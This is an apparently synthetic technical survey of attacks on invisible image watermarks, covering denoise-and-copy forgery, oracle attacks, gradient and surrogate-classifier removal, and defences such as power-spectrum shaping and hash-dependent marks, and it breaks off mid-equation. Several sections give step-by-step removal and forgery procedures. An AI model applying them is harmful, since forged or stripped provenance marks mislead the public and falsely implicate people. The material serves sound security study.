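# Removing and forging image watermarks by gradient, using a learned preference model

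## Invisible image watermarks, their detectors and what an attacker can see

An invisible image watermark is a message hidden in an image by changing the pixels too slightly for viewers to notice. A suitable program can recover the message. Press agencies and camera makers use these watermarks to authenticate real photographs, but in recent years their main use has been to record provenance, in this case that an image came from a particular AI system. File metadata can hold the same record in more detail, but software often strips it by accident and anyone can delete it. A watermark can survive a screenshot or recompression because it is part of the pixels.

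Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, showed that an attacker with one watermarked image and no access to the detector can remove the watermark or copy it onto other images. The attack works on several published watermarking methods. It follows the gradient of a network trained to prefer original images over copies with computer-generated patterns added, and the training used no real watermarks.

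That attack concerns post-hoc watermarks, which a program adds to a finished image (the cover image). In-generation watermarks are instead built in while a model generates the picture. Post-hoc marks always reduce image quality slightly, which in-generation marks can avoid. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind accepted that loss. One post-hoc scheme covers every present and future image model, while an in-generation scheme is tied to one architecture and may need its own detector. Detection speed also mattered, because Google expects to check images orders of magnitude more often than it marks them, and some in-generation schemes have to reverse the generating process at every check, which takes a lot of computation.

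Google announced its system, SynthID, in August 2023 and applies it to all the imagery its AI products generate. By October 2025 it had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, and a year later Google put the total at more than 180 billion pieces of content, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). OpenAI adds SynthID marks, alongside metadata, to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. Meta and Adobe have published post-hoc schemes, Video Seal and TrustMark. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of generative AI to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable format. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers with systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines for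 a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code with practical steps, though following such a code does not give a provider a legal presumption of compliance.

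### Training the encoder and the decoder

A post-hoc scheme consists of two neural networks. The encoder $f$ takes a cover image $x$ and a string of bits $c = (c_1, \dots, c_C)$, each written as $+1$ or $-1$, and returns the marked image $f(x, c)$. The difference $w = f(x, c) - x$ is the residual, a faint pattern spread over the picture. The decoder $g$ takes an image, without the original, and outputs one number per bit, whose sign gives the bit. TrustMark carries 100 bits, the current Video Seal carries 256, and the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners carries 136.

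Older schemes relied on transforms that engineers chose by hand, such as wavelets, and wrote the message into the coefficients. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, trace the neural recipe to a 2018 system named HiDDeN. Its successors have mostly changed the architecture and kept the recipe, in which each training step runs as follows:

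1. The training program draws an image and a random message, and the encoder produces a marked image.
2. The program damages the marked image with a randomly chosen distortion $t$, such as JPEG compression, a crop, a rotation or a change of brightness.
3. The decoder reads the damaged image, and a loss function $\ell$ scores how far its output is from the true message.
4. The program adjusts the weights of both networks to lower that loss, while a limit on visible change keeps the marked image close to the cover.

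In symbols, the two networks together solve

$$\min_{f,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,c,\,t}\big[\,\ell\big(g(t(f(x,c))),\,c\big)\,\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d\big(x, f(x,c)\big)\le \epsilon ,$$

where $d$ measures perceived difference and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference the designer will tolerate. No designer picks the pattern. The encoder settles on whatever residual the decoder can still read after the damage. A larger $\epsilon$ makes the mark sturdier and easier to see, and a longer message makes everything harder, so developers trade robustness, quality and payload against one another.

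The expectation sign denotes an average over the distortions that the developers thought to include. Gowal and colleagues found that the usual lists often omitted small rotations, mirror flips and several kinds of noise, and they assembled 30 basic transformations for their own tests. An attacker, however, looks for the single change that does the most harm. Training against such an attacker would mean replacing the average with a maximum, a problem that Gowal and colleagues call largely unsolved. For SynthID, they sought this worst-case robustness only against attackers with limited information and computing power.

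Nothing in the formula forces the residual to depend on the cover image, and Souček and colleagues observe that many encoders therefore produce much the same pattern for every image. The recipe also has no secret key, an omission that several designs from 2026 are meant to fix.

### From decoded bits to a verdict

The decoder returns a bit string for any image at all, including a holiday snapshot that nobody ever marked. Something else must decide whether the string means anything. The simplest detector compares the decoded bits $\hat c_i$ with the message the owner expects and counts the matches,

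$$M=\sum_{i=1}^{C}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat c_i=c_i\big],\qquad \text{bit accuracy}=\frac{M}{C}.$$

Researchers usually report bit accuracy as an average over many test images. A perfect reading scores 1, and pure guessing scores 0.5.

Suppose that on an unmarked image each decoded bit agrees with the expected one half of the time, independently of the rest, like a fair coin. Then $M$ follows a binomial distribution, and the probability that an unmarked image reaches $T$ or more matches by luck is

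$$P(M\ge T)=\frac{1}{2^{C}}\sum_{k=T}^{C}\binom{C}{k}.$$

This is the false positive rate of a detector with threshold $T$. The owner chooses the rate first and then takes the smallest $T$ that achieves it.

*Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) uses a false-positive rate of one in a million in its tests. For a 100-bit message, an unmarked image matches 50 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The formula gives a false-positive rate of about 2.3 in a million at $T=73$ and 0.83 in a million at $T=74$. To stay below one in a million, the detector therefore calls an image watermarked only when at least 74 bits match. A marked image can have up to 26 bits flipped by compression or cropping and still pass.

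The required share of correct bits depends heavily on the length of the message:

| Message length | Matches needed | Share of bits | False positives per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 30 | 94% | 0.12 |
| 100 bits | 74 | 74% | 0.83 |
| 256 bits | 167 | 65% | 0.62 |

For this reason, bit accuracies from different schemes can't be compared directly, as Souček and colleagues caution about their own results. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, matching 90% of 32 bits (about 29) is not enough to detect a watermark, while matching 70% of 256 bits exceeds the threshold by a dozen bits.

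Checking an image against several messages raises the chance of a false match. If a provider gives each of a thousand customers a different 100-bit message and checks every image against all of them, that chance grows up to a thousandfold, to nearly one in 1,200. To bring it back under one in a million, the provider would have to raise the threshold from 74 to 80 matching bits.

The coin-flip assumption is also only an approximation. A real decoder may lean towards certain bits on natural images, or produce bits that rise and fall together, and then the true false positive rate differs from the calculated one. Gesny and Giboulot correct for this by applying a linear transformation to the decoder's raw outputs, so that they behave like independent noise before the test. Google avoids the assumption altogether. SynthID has a separate output for "marked or unmarked", and Gowal and colleagues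 calibrate it on a held-out set of $n$ unmarked images. For a new image they compute

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{unmarked calibration images that score at least as high}\}}{n+1}$$

and declare a watermark when $p$ falls below the chosen rate. No model of the bits enters the formula, but the smallest value it can produce is $1/(n+1)$, so a rate of one in a million takes about a million calibration images. Google's published comparison with other schemes uses a looser rate, one in a thousand.

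### Measuring visible change

An attack that ruins the picture proves little, since any watermark disappears if one paints over the image. Researchers therefore report the damage next to the success rate, usually as the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For two images $x$ and $y$ with $D$ pixel values each, on a scale from 0 to 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR}(x,y)=10\,\log_{10}\frac{D}{\lVert x-y\rVert^2},$$

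where $\lVert x-y\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between matching pixel values. The unit is the decibel, and higher means closer. At 42 dB, the strength at which Gesny and Giboulot embed every watermark they compare, the typical pixel value differs by about 2 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. At 30 dB the typical difference is 8 steps. Every further drop of 20 dB multiplies it by ten.

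PSNR doesn't depend on where in the image the change falls. A change of eight steps may be invisible in foliage but obvious in a clear sky. Gowal and colleagues use PSNR mainly to compare versions of their system, and rely on people to judge whether the watermark is invisible. In their internal trials, team members see the original and the marked copy side by side and try to pick out the marked one. The developers want them to succeed about half the time, give or take ten percentage points. Black-and-white photographs, logos, pixel art and smooth gradients are the most difficult cases.

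An attacked image's PSNR also depends on which image it is compared with. Gesny and Giboulot compare it with the watermarked image, whereas Souček and colleagues compare it with the clean original. If the watermark was embedded at 42 dB, an attack that restored the original exactly would score 42 dB under the first convention and infinity under the second.

### Gradients with respect to pixels

Many attacks on neural watermarks use gradients. If a network with weights $\theta$ turns an image $x$ into a single score $s(x;\theta)$, backpropagation can compute the gradient of that score with respect to either the image or the weights. For a watermark decoder, the score might be $\sum_i c_i\, g_i(x)$, which is high when the outputs $g_i(x)$ agree strongly with message $c$.

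In training, the developer holds the images fixed and computes how a loss would change if each weight changed slightly. This gradient, $\nabla_\theta L$, has one entry per weight and is usually averaged over a batch of images. The developer then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, which slightly changes how the network treats every image.

An attacker does the reverse. He leaves the weights alone and asks how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel value of one particular image. This gradient, $\nabla_x s$, has the shape of the image itself: about 3.1 million entries for a colour picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels. He then edits the picture,

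$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\eta\,\nabla_x s(x;\theta),$$

with a small step size $\eta$, and repeats. The network stays as it was and only this image changes. A plus sign raises the score and a minus sign lowers it, so one gradient serves someone who wants the detector to fire and someone who wants it silent.

The changes can stay tiny because there are so many of them. For a small edit $\delta$,

$$s(x+\delta)\approx s(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i .$$

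Changing every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, each in the direction that increases the score $s$, raises the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|\partial s/\partial x_i|$. Millions of negligible terms add up to a large change. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its contributions mostly cancel. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting images adversarial examples, and a decoder that withstands JPEG compression and cropping can still fail on them.

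The attacker needs the detector network itself to compute $\nabla_x s$ exactly. Without it, he can compute an edit on a surrogate, another network that stands in for the detector, and hope that the edit transfers, meaning that it also works on the detector.

### Removal and forgery

Removal makes a detector classify a marked image as unmarked. Someone could use it to pass off a generated picture as a photograph or to claim another person's work. Forgery makes the detector find somebody's mark in an unrelated image. A forger can falsely attribute an incriminating picture to a company or, where the message identifies a customer, to that customer. A forger can also put an AI company's mark on a genuine photograph so that it is taken for synthetic, or flood a detection service with false alarms until people stop trusting it. Where the watermark instead certifies real photographs, as with cameras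 and press agencies, a forged mark makes a fabricated scene look like a genuine news picture.

Forging a watermark is also harder than removing one. With the 100-bit detector above, removal succeeds once any 27 bits have flipped. The detector then treats the image as unmarked at a bit accuracy of 0.73, so the attacker does not need to reach 0.5. A forger starts with an image that matches about 50 bits by chance and must make at least 24 more match a message he may not know. Blurring or adding noise can destroy information but cannot supply the missing bits. He needs a source for the pattern, and the obvious one is an image that already carries it.

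Operators also do not weigh the two harms equally. If a company publishes its decoder, removal becomes so easy that Gowal and colleagues consider it a less relevant threat and focus on false positives instead.

### What the attacker can see

How hard it is to remove or forge a watermark depends mostly on the attacker's access to the detector. The easiest case for the attacker is full access, including the weights, which lets him compute exact pixel gradients and check his progress at every step. Anyone who downloads an open scheme such as TrustMark or Video Seal has this access. Cryptographers routinely design for this case, on the principle that a system should stay secure when everything except the key is public, but a watermarking scheme without a key has no secret left once its decoder is public.

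An attacker with less access can submit images but receives only a yes or no from the detector, without a gradient. The attacker can still search for an image at which the answer flips, try small changes to it, and infer from the replies which direction crosses the boundary. This takes many queries; Gesny and Giboulot allowed 2,000 per image in their experiments. An operator can make the search slower and more expensive by limiting how often anyone may query the detector.

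Yes/no access to deployed watermark detectors has become much more common. In October 2025 Google still restricted its SynthID verification service to trusted testers. On 7 October 2026 it opened a standalone checking platform to the public, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models* that support for Apple's models would follow. OpenAI runs a similar page that tells visitors whether an uploaded file carries a SynthID mark, and it added programmatic access to its verification service in July 2026. Some of this exposure is unavoidable, because a detector does little for provenance unless people can use it.

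An attacker without a detector may still have a large collection of marked images. If the residual is nearly the same in all of them, he can average the images, which blurs their differing contents into a smooth background and leaves the common pattern. In their comparison, Souček and colleagues used 100 images for this baseline and 1,000 for a rival method that trains a network to imitate the watermark. Other published forgery methods need thousands or tens of thousands. The images must all carry the same hidden message, so an operator can make them hard to collect by varying the message by user or date. A customer of a watermarking service can get the exact residual by subtracting the image they sent in from the one they got back.

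Souček and colleagues build their threat model on the attacker with the least access. Alice watermarks her pictures, and Bob obtains a single one, with no clean copy, no decoder and no knowledge of her method. He cannot average several marked images, and he cannot test whether an attempt has worked. Varying the message from picture to picture does not hinder him, since he copies whatever message his image holds. If he could guess the unmarked cover image well enough, he could subtract it from the marked one to get the residual, but he can base that guess only on general knowledge of what unmarked pictures look like.

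## 2000 to 2006: estimating a watermark by filtering and copying it to another image

Bob needs a plausible clean version of a marked picture, which he can make with an ordinary noise filter. In 1998 Langelaar, Lagendijk and Biemond applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, to a marked image. They used the difference between the two images as an estimate of the watermark, cleaned it up and subtracted it at double strength to remove the mark. In *Attack modelling* (2001), Voloshynovskyy, Pereira and colleagues judged that this method worked well only against marks made of fine detail.

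Most watermarks of the time were faint, noise-like patterns that a program generated from a secret key and added to the pixels. The marked image was simply $y = x + w$, the cover image plus the pattern. To check an image of $N$ pixels, the detector regenerated the pattern from the key and computed the correlation

$$s(y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,w_i ,$$

and it reported a watermark when $s(y)$ exceeded a threshold.

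### Copying a mark without the key

Kutter, Voloshynovskyy and Herrigel (2000), in *Watermark copy attack*, found a different use for the estimated pattern. They added it to another image, so that the detector found the owner's mark in a picture the owner had never marked. A forger needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the algorithm, because he copies the pattern that the key produced. In the version that Voloshynovskyy and colleagues describe, the attack has four steps:

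1. The forger denoises the marked image $y$ to get an estimate $\hat x$ of the cover image.
2. He subtracts, $\hat w = y-\hat x$, and treats this residual as the watermark.
3. For the target image $z$ he computes a mask $M$, which sets how much change each pixel can take before a viewer notices. Bright areas can take more than dark ones, and textured areas usually more than flat ones.
4. He adds the mark, $z_{\text{forged}} = z+\beta M\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat w)$, where $\beta$ sets the overall strength.

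The forgery uses only the sign of the estimated watermark. The size of each change comes from the target image, so the estimate can still be useful even if its magnitudes are badly wrong.

Kutter and colleagues tried the attack on commercial and non-commercial schemes and found it very effective. Voloshynovskyy and colleagues gave numbers for three unnamed or in-house schemes, on five small images each. One commercial program added its mark directly to the pixel values, and its detector accepted the copied mark every time. A second commercial program and an academic scheme worked on frequency coefficients, and their detectors never accepted a copy. Denoising alone erased the marks of both commercial programs in every trial, while the academic scheme's mark survived 93% of the time. The second commercial program therefore withstood forgery but not removal, even though both attacks used much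 the same filters.

The copy attack assumes that a watermark is a pattern added to the image. Some schemes instead round each value to one of two interleaved grids, and the choice of grid encodes the bit. Suppose multiples of 20 stand for 0, and 10, 30, 50 and so on stand for 1. To write a 0 into the value 47, the encoder changes it to 40, so the residual is $-7$. If a forger adds $-7$ to a pixel with value 93 in another image, he gets 86. The nearest grid value is 90, so the decoder reads a 1 instead of a 0. Voloshynovskyy, Pereira and colleagues (2001), in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks*, point out that even a perfect estimate of the residual is very unlikely to be a valid mark in another image.

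### Why a denoiser finds the watermark

A denoiser is built on a statistical model of natural images. Voloshynovskyy and colleagues write the denoising step as a search for the most probable cover image,

$$\hat x=\arg\max_{\tilde x}\big[\ln p_w(y-\tilde x)+\ln p_x(\tilde x)\big].$$

The first term is high when the residual $y-\tilde x$ looks like a typical watermark, and the second is high when the candidate $\tilde x$ looks like a typical picture. Neither term depends on the key or the detector. Anything that is improbable in a natural image and faint enough to pass for a watermark goes into the residual, including some of the image's own film grain and fine texture.

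The Wiener filter is the solution for one simple pair of models. It assumes that each pixel of the cover image varies around a local average $\mu$ with a local variance $\sigma_x^2$, and that the watermark is independent noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$, both following a normal distribution. The estimate of the watermark is then

$$\hat w=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_w^2}\,(y-\mu).$$

The attacker computes the mean $\mu$ and the total variance in a small window around each pixel. He can measure the watermark's variance $\sigma_w^2$ in flat parts of the picture, where little else varies, and subtract it from the total variance to get the original image's variance $\sigma_x^2$.

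A distortion of 42 dB allows a watermark with a typical strength of about 2 grey levels, so $\sigma_w^2=4$. In a clear sky that varies by 1 grey level, the filter assigns 80% of each pixel's deviation to the watermark, and under the model's assumptions $\hat w$ has the right sign at about 85% of the pixels. In foliage that varies by 20 grey levels, the filter assigns 1% to the watermark, and the sign is right at 53% of the pixels, which is barely better than guessing.

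Even the estimate from the foliage can be good enough to trigger the detector. If the forger adds the estimated signs to a new image at a strength of 2 grey levels, the estimate from the sky raises the correlation $s$ by about 71% as much as the genuine mark would, and the one from the foliage by about 8%. In a target image of a million pixels, with texture like the foliage and pixels that vary independently, that 8% still puts $s$ about eight standard deviations above the average for unmarked images, while a detector set to one false positive in a million has a threshold of just under five. Designers spread a mark over many pixels so that the detector can still find it after compression, but this also makes up for errors in a forger's estimate.

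### Su and Girod's power-spectrum condition

If the filter works by separating the mark from the picture, the designer can make the two harder to tell apart. Su and Girod (2002), in *Power-Spectrum Condition for Energy-Efficient Watermarking*, worked out how. They described the image and the watermark by their power spectra $\Phi_x(\omega)$ and $\Phi_w(\omega)$, which record how much energy each has at every spatial frequency $\omega$, from broad shading to fine detail. In these terms the Wiener filter multiplies each frequency of the marked image by

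$$H(\omega)=\frac{\Phi_w(\omega)}{\Phi_x(\omega)+\Phi_w(\omega)} .$$

Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. A watermark with equal energy at all frequencies therefore stands out in the fine detail, where $H$ is large and the estimate is good.

The part of the mark's energy that the filter cannot recover at a given frequency is $\Phi_x\Phi_w/(\Phi_x+\Phi_w)$. If the designer adds a little more energy to the mark there, the unrecoverable part grows at the rate

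$$\left(\frac{\Phi_x}{\Phi_x+\Phi_w}\right)^{2}.$$

With a fixed energy budget, the designer should move energy from frequencies where this rate is low to frequencies where it is high, until it is the same everywhere. That happens when $\Phi_w/\Phi_x$ is constant, or

$$\Phi_w(\omega)=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_x^2}\,\Phi_x(\omega),$$

where the variances now refer to the whole image. This is the power-spectrum condition: a watermark is hardest to estimate when its spectrum is proportional to the image's.

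Suppose a mark meets the condition and has a hundredth of the image's power, which Su and Girod give as a rough upper limit for invisibility. $H$ is then $1/101$ at every frequency, so the attacker's estimate of the watermark is the marked image at about 1% of its contrast. To bring the expected correlation down to zero, where the detector misses the mark at least half the time, the attacker would have to subtract 101 times this estimate, which would leave a blank picture.

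Marks far from meeting the power-spectrum condition do much worse. In Su and Girod's *Fundamental Performance Limits of Power-Spectrum Condition-Compliant Watermarks* (2000), the attacked image can end up closer to the original than the marked image was, even though the detector no longer finds the mark. Voloshynovskyy and colleagues saw this in practice when they denoised a marked portrait and added small errors in the textured areas to confuse the decoder. The software no longer found the mark, and the PSNR against the original rose from 35.3 to 35.5 dB.

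The proof covers attacks that apply one linear filter to the whole image, and a correlation detector that does not adjust for the attack. Su and Girod justified assuming such a detector by noting that an owner can rarely change one after deployment. In their numerical experiments with a better detector, marks with a flat spectrum did better under light attacks, and marks that meet the condition did better under heavy ones. Voloshynovskyy and colleagues objected to the assumption that an image has the same statistics throughout, which no real photograph satisfies. They recommended making the mark stronger near edges and in texture, where a local Wiener filter recovers little of it.

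The condition protects only partly against forgery. A copied mark would be weak, like the one from the foliage, but the pattern still fits any image, so a customer who has the exact residual can add it to any other image.

### Finding the pattern by querying the detector

A second kind of attack from the same years, called a sensitivity attack or oracle attack, needs only a detector that the attacker can query, not a model of images. Voloshynovskyy and colleagues cite a 1998 paper by Cox and Linnartz as one of its sources. The attack works as follows against the correlation detector above.

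The attacker first degrades the marked image, for instance by lowering its contrast, until $s$ is only a small margin $m$ above the threshold and the verdict is about to flip. He then changes one pixel at a time and queries the detector after each change. The verdict flips when the change to pixel $i$ reaches

$$\delta_i=-\frac{Nm}{w_i},$$

so a pixel where the pattern is strong needs a small change, and the direction of the change gives the sign of $w_i$. After going through all the pixels he knows the pattern up to a constant factor. He can subtract it from the original marked image or, in a purely additive scheme, add it to another one. The secret key doesn't help the owner, because the detector's answers reveal the pattern itself.

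This pattern is also the gradient of the detector's score with respect to the pixels, since $\partial s/\partial y_i=w_i/N$. The attacker measures this gradient by trial and error, but if he had the detector's weights, he could compute it in one pass of backpropagation. One set of measurements is enough for a correlation detector because its gradient is the same for every image. A neural detector's gradient changes between images, so measurements on one may be of little use on another.

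These attacks need at least one query per pixel value, and even a black-and-white image of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 of them. *Attacks on Digital Watermarks* describes such attacks as impractical in most cases because of the computation involved. Gesny and Giboulot's limit of 2,000 queries would cover less than 1% of those pixels, so later attackers had to search more efficiently.

### Tying the mark to its image

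The designer's remaining option was to make the mark valid only on its own image. In 2003 Barr, Bradley and Hannigan proposed tying the watermark to a signature of the image, a short summary of its content. The detector computes the signature of the image it receives and compares it with the one in the mark. If someone has copied the mark from another image, the two signatures should not match. The signature takes up part of the message, and the scheme does not prevent removal.

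*On the Security of Mesh-Based Media Hash-Dependent Watermarking Against Protocol Attacks* uses a media hash as the signature. This hash stays nearly the same under compression and other mild processing, so the detector can compute it without the original image. A cryptographic hash would not work because it changes completely when a single pixel changes, and embedding the watermark changes many pixels.

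Lu, Sun and colleagues (2005), in *Media Hash-dependent Image Watermarking Resilient Against Both Geometric Attacks and Estimation Attacks*, mixed the hash into the watermark; Lu and colleagues published the journal version in 2006. Their encoder finds prominent points in the picture, joins them into a mesh of triangles and marks each triangle separately. It warps each triangle to a standard shape and computes 64 hash bits from it. Each bit records which of two small blocks has the larger value at a chosen frequency, and the secret key determines the pairs of blocks. The encoder repeats the hash to get 128 bits, combines it with the owner's 128-bit watermark and writes the result into the triangle nine times.

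The detector rebuilds the triangles, reads the mixed bits with a Wiener filter, recomputes the hash and uses it to undo the mixing. It counts a triangle as marked if at most 37.5% of the recovered bits differ from the owner's watermark. In a forged image, the detector would undo the mixing with the wrong hash, and about half the bits would be wrong. The triangles would also lie in different places. The hash also gives every triangle a different pattern, so an attacker can't get a cleaner copy of the mark by averaging the estimates from all the triangles of one picture.

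The scheme is slower and more fragile than a plain additive mark. The detector has to try three filter sizes to find the right points, and six ways of matching each triangle's corners. The marks are fairly strong, with a PSNR of 36 to 38 dB in the tests. On a highly textured photograph of a baboon, the detector recognised only 8 of 108 triangles after a slight blur, which was still enough to detect the watermark. After the heaviest JPEG compression, it recognised 1 of 124 and failed to detect the watermark. The hash gives little protection against removal, because the detector extracts the mark with a Wiener filter, and an attacker can run the same filter and subtract the result.

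A media hash that tolerates compression will also tolerate some deliberate edits, so a forger may be able to alter part of a marked picture and keep its mark. *Constructing Secure Content-Dependent Watermarking Scheme Using Homomorphic Encryption* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2007) argued that some earlier content-dependent designs also had cryptographic weaknesses. Researchers tested the hash-dependent scheme again in 2026.

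### The limits of a hand-made filter

The copy attack remained relevant after neural networks took over watermark design. *Evaluation of Security of ML-based Watermarking* (2024) tested copying and removal on marks embedded through the internal representations of large pretrained image models. But the filters of 2000 described a photograph by little more than local averages and variances, or by a power spectrum. This description is enough to expose a faint pattern in a clear sky. Accurate prediction is much harder at edges and in texture, as Voloshynovskyy and colleagues acknowledged, and careful designers put the mark in those areas.

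A power spectrum records how much of each frequency an image contains, but not how the frequencies line up to form an edge or a leaf. A Wiener filter built on a photograph's spectrum therefore cannot distinguish the photograph from noise with the same spectrum, even though the two look nothing alike. A model trained on many clean photographs can learn this structure, and in 2025 Souček and colleagues used one in place of the filter.

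## 2023 to early 2025: following the gradient of the real detector or of a substitute

From 2023, researchers attacked neural watermarks by following the gradient of the detector, or of a surrogate, instead of relying on a model of clean photographs. With full access to the detector, they removed the watermark almost every time. Attacks using a surrogate had mixed results, depending mostly on how similar the surrogate was to the real detector.

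### Attacking the decoder itself

Jiang, Zhang and Gong (2023), in *Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content*, assumed the attacker has the decoder but not the encoder, the owner's message or the detection threshold. They thought this plausible because Stable Diffusion's decoder was already public, a user could extract a decoder from an app, and a partner company or an employee could leak one.

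The obvious attack is to flip every bit. Let $y$ be the marked image and $\hat c(y)$ the message that the decoder reads from it, as a string of $+1$s and $-1$s. The attacker looks for the smallest edit $\delta$ that reverses the whole string:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat c(y+\delta)=-\hat c(y),$$

where $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. If the decoder read the owner's message correctly before, the bit accuracy drops from 1 to 0.

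An owner can easily catch this. An unmarked image matches about half the bits, so an image that matches almost none is as suspicious as one that matches almost all. Jiang and colleagues therefore proposed a two-sided detector, which flags both extremes. For the 100-bit detector described earlier, with a false positive rate of one in a million, the threshold rises only from 74 matching bits to 75, and the detector also flags any image with 25 matches or fewer. They proved that a fully flipped message always evades a one-sided detector but never a two-sided one.

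They then replaced the flipped message with a random one. The attacker draws a string $m$ by tossing a fair coin for each bit, and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \ell\big(g(y+\delta),\,m\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le r,\qquad \mathrm{BA}\big(\hat c(y+\delta),\,m\big)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

Here $g$ gives the decoder's raw outputs, $\ell$ measures their distance from $m$, $r$ limits the change to each pixel value, $\mathrm{BA}$ is the share of matching bits, and $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. The loss uses the raw outputs because the final bits change in jumps, so they provide no useful gradient.

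The attacker does not know the owner's message, but a random message $m$ matches it in about half its bits. If the decoder outputs exactly $m$, the number of matching bits follows the same binomial distribution as for an unmarked image. The detector then flags the attacked image about as often as an unmarked one, and lowering the threshold to catch more attacked images also flags more unmarked ones. A random message also takes a smaller edit than a flipped one, because about half the bits already have the value the attacker wants.

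The search for $\delta$ works as follows:

1. The attacker sets a limit $r$ and starts from $\delta=0$.
2. He computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and takes a small step that lowers the loss.
3. If any pixel change exceeds $r$, he scales $\delta$ back to the limit.
4. He repeats these steps until the decoder reads nearly all of $m$, or until he runs out of steps.
5. He lowers $r$ after a success and raises it after a failure, to home in on the smallest limit that works.

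Steps 2 and 3 are known as projected gradient descent, and nearly all the attacks below use it in some form.

Jiang and colleagues tested the attack on HiDDeN with 30-bit messages and on UDH, another neural scheme, with 256-bit messages. The success rates were close to the calculated ones. JPEG compression, noise, blur and contrast changes never evaded the detector when they were limited to altering pixels no more than the attack did. When the attack was among the distortions used in training, it needed larger edits, but these were still hard to see. The tests used only 100 images from each of three collections, at 128 by 128 pixels.

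The same paper includes an attack for someone who can only query the detector. The attacker compresses the marked image with JPEG until the detector no longer flags it, then moves the result back towards the marked image in steps, keeping only versions that remain unflagged. With 30 queries per image, the largest pixel change averaged about 8 grey levels on HiDDeN. Noise needed 28 levels to evade the detector about as often, and JPEG compression alone needed 54. The oracle attacks of the 1990s would have needed about 49,000 queries for a colour image of this size, but they recovered the whole pattern, while this method only finds an edit for one image.

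### Surrogate classifiers

Jiang and colleagues also tried the attack without access to the detector. They trained their own encoder and decoder with the owner's algorithm on different images, then attacked that decoder. As they lowered the real detector's threshold, the success rate fell to zero. The two decoders extracted different messages from the same image. This is to be expected, since nothing in the training fixes which pattern stands for which bit.

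A surrogate that only has to tell marked images from unmarked ones avoids this problem, because it has no bits to match. In *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) used such a classifier against watermarks that had resisted their other attack, in which a diffusion model adds noise to an image and then removes it. They ran projected gradient descent on ResNet-18, a small standard image-recognition network. Their targets included Tree-Ring and StegaStamp, a post-hoc scheme for photographs of printed pictures, whose mark therefore has to survive heavy distortion. Tree-Ring was more vulnerable, and changes of at most 2 grey levels per pixel value made its detector useless.

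Tree-Ring is an in-generation watermark. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture, and Tree-Ring writes concentric rings into the Fourier transform of that starting noise. The detector uses an autoencoder to compress the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called its latent representation. It then runs the generating process backwards to estimate the starting noise and checks its Fourier transform for the rings.

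Saberi and colleagues had to train their surrogate on both marked and unmarked images from the same generator. In *WAVES*, a benchmark of 26 attacks, An, Ding and colleagues (2024) called this unrealistic for a commercial service that marks everything it produces. They tried two alternatives. The first used ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, as the unmarked images. The second used only marked images. The attacker collected images that the service had made from the same prompts but marked with two different users' messages, and trained the surrogate to tell the two users apart.

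An and colleagues measured how many marked images the real detector still found at a false positive rate of one in a thousand, averaged over several attack strengths:

| Surrogate's training images | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked and unmarked, same generator | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Marked images and real photographs | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Marked images with two different messages | 49% | 99.9% | 100% |

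Stable Signature builds its mark into the last stage of an image generator. Attacks using surrogate classifiers barely affected this mark, but when An and colleagues passed the marked images through a different diffusion model, the detection rate fell to almost zero.

The photographs failed because they differ from generated pictures in texture, lighting, framing and other ways besides the watermark. A classifier can use those differences to separate the two groups, and following its gradient then changes those features and leaves the watermark in place. Using training images that differed only in the watermark, or in its message, solved this problem for Tree-Ring but not for the other two schemes. An and colleagues suggested that even for Tree-Ring, the surrogate relied on different features from the real detector.

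Even the successful attacks on Tree-Ring disturbed the whole latent representation rather than the watermark specifically. Tree-Ring's detector can't recover the starting noise unless that representation is fairly accurate. An and colleagues got a similar result without a surrogate, by pushing a picture's latent representation as far as possible from its original value. Average detection fell to 45% when they used the generator's own autoencoder, but stayed between 89% and 95% with other public encoders.

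Running the surrogate attack in reverse failed to forge a mark, because disturbing the latent representation does not add the right rings. Similarly, edits made with the surrogate that could tell two users apart did not reliably make the first user's images pass as the second user's, and often led the detector to attribute them to a third user.

### Why an accurate surrogate can fail

The reason lies in the gradients. Let $s$ be the real detector's score and $s'$ the surrogate's. Suppose the attacker moves the image a short distance $\eta$ in the direction that lowers $s'$ fastest. The real score then changes by about

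$$s(y+\delta)-s(y)\approx-\eta\,\lVert\nabla s(y)\rVert\cos\theta ,$$

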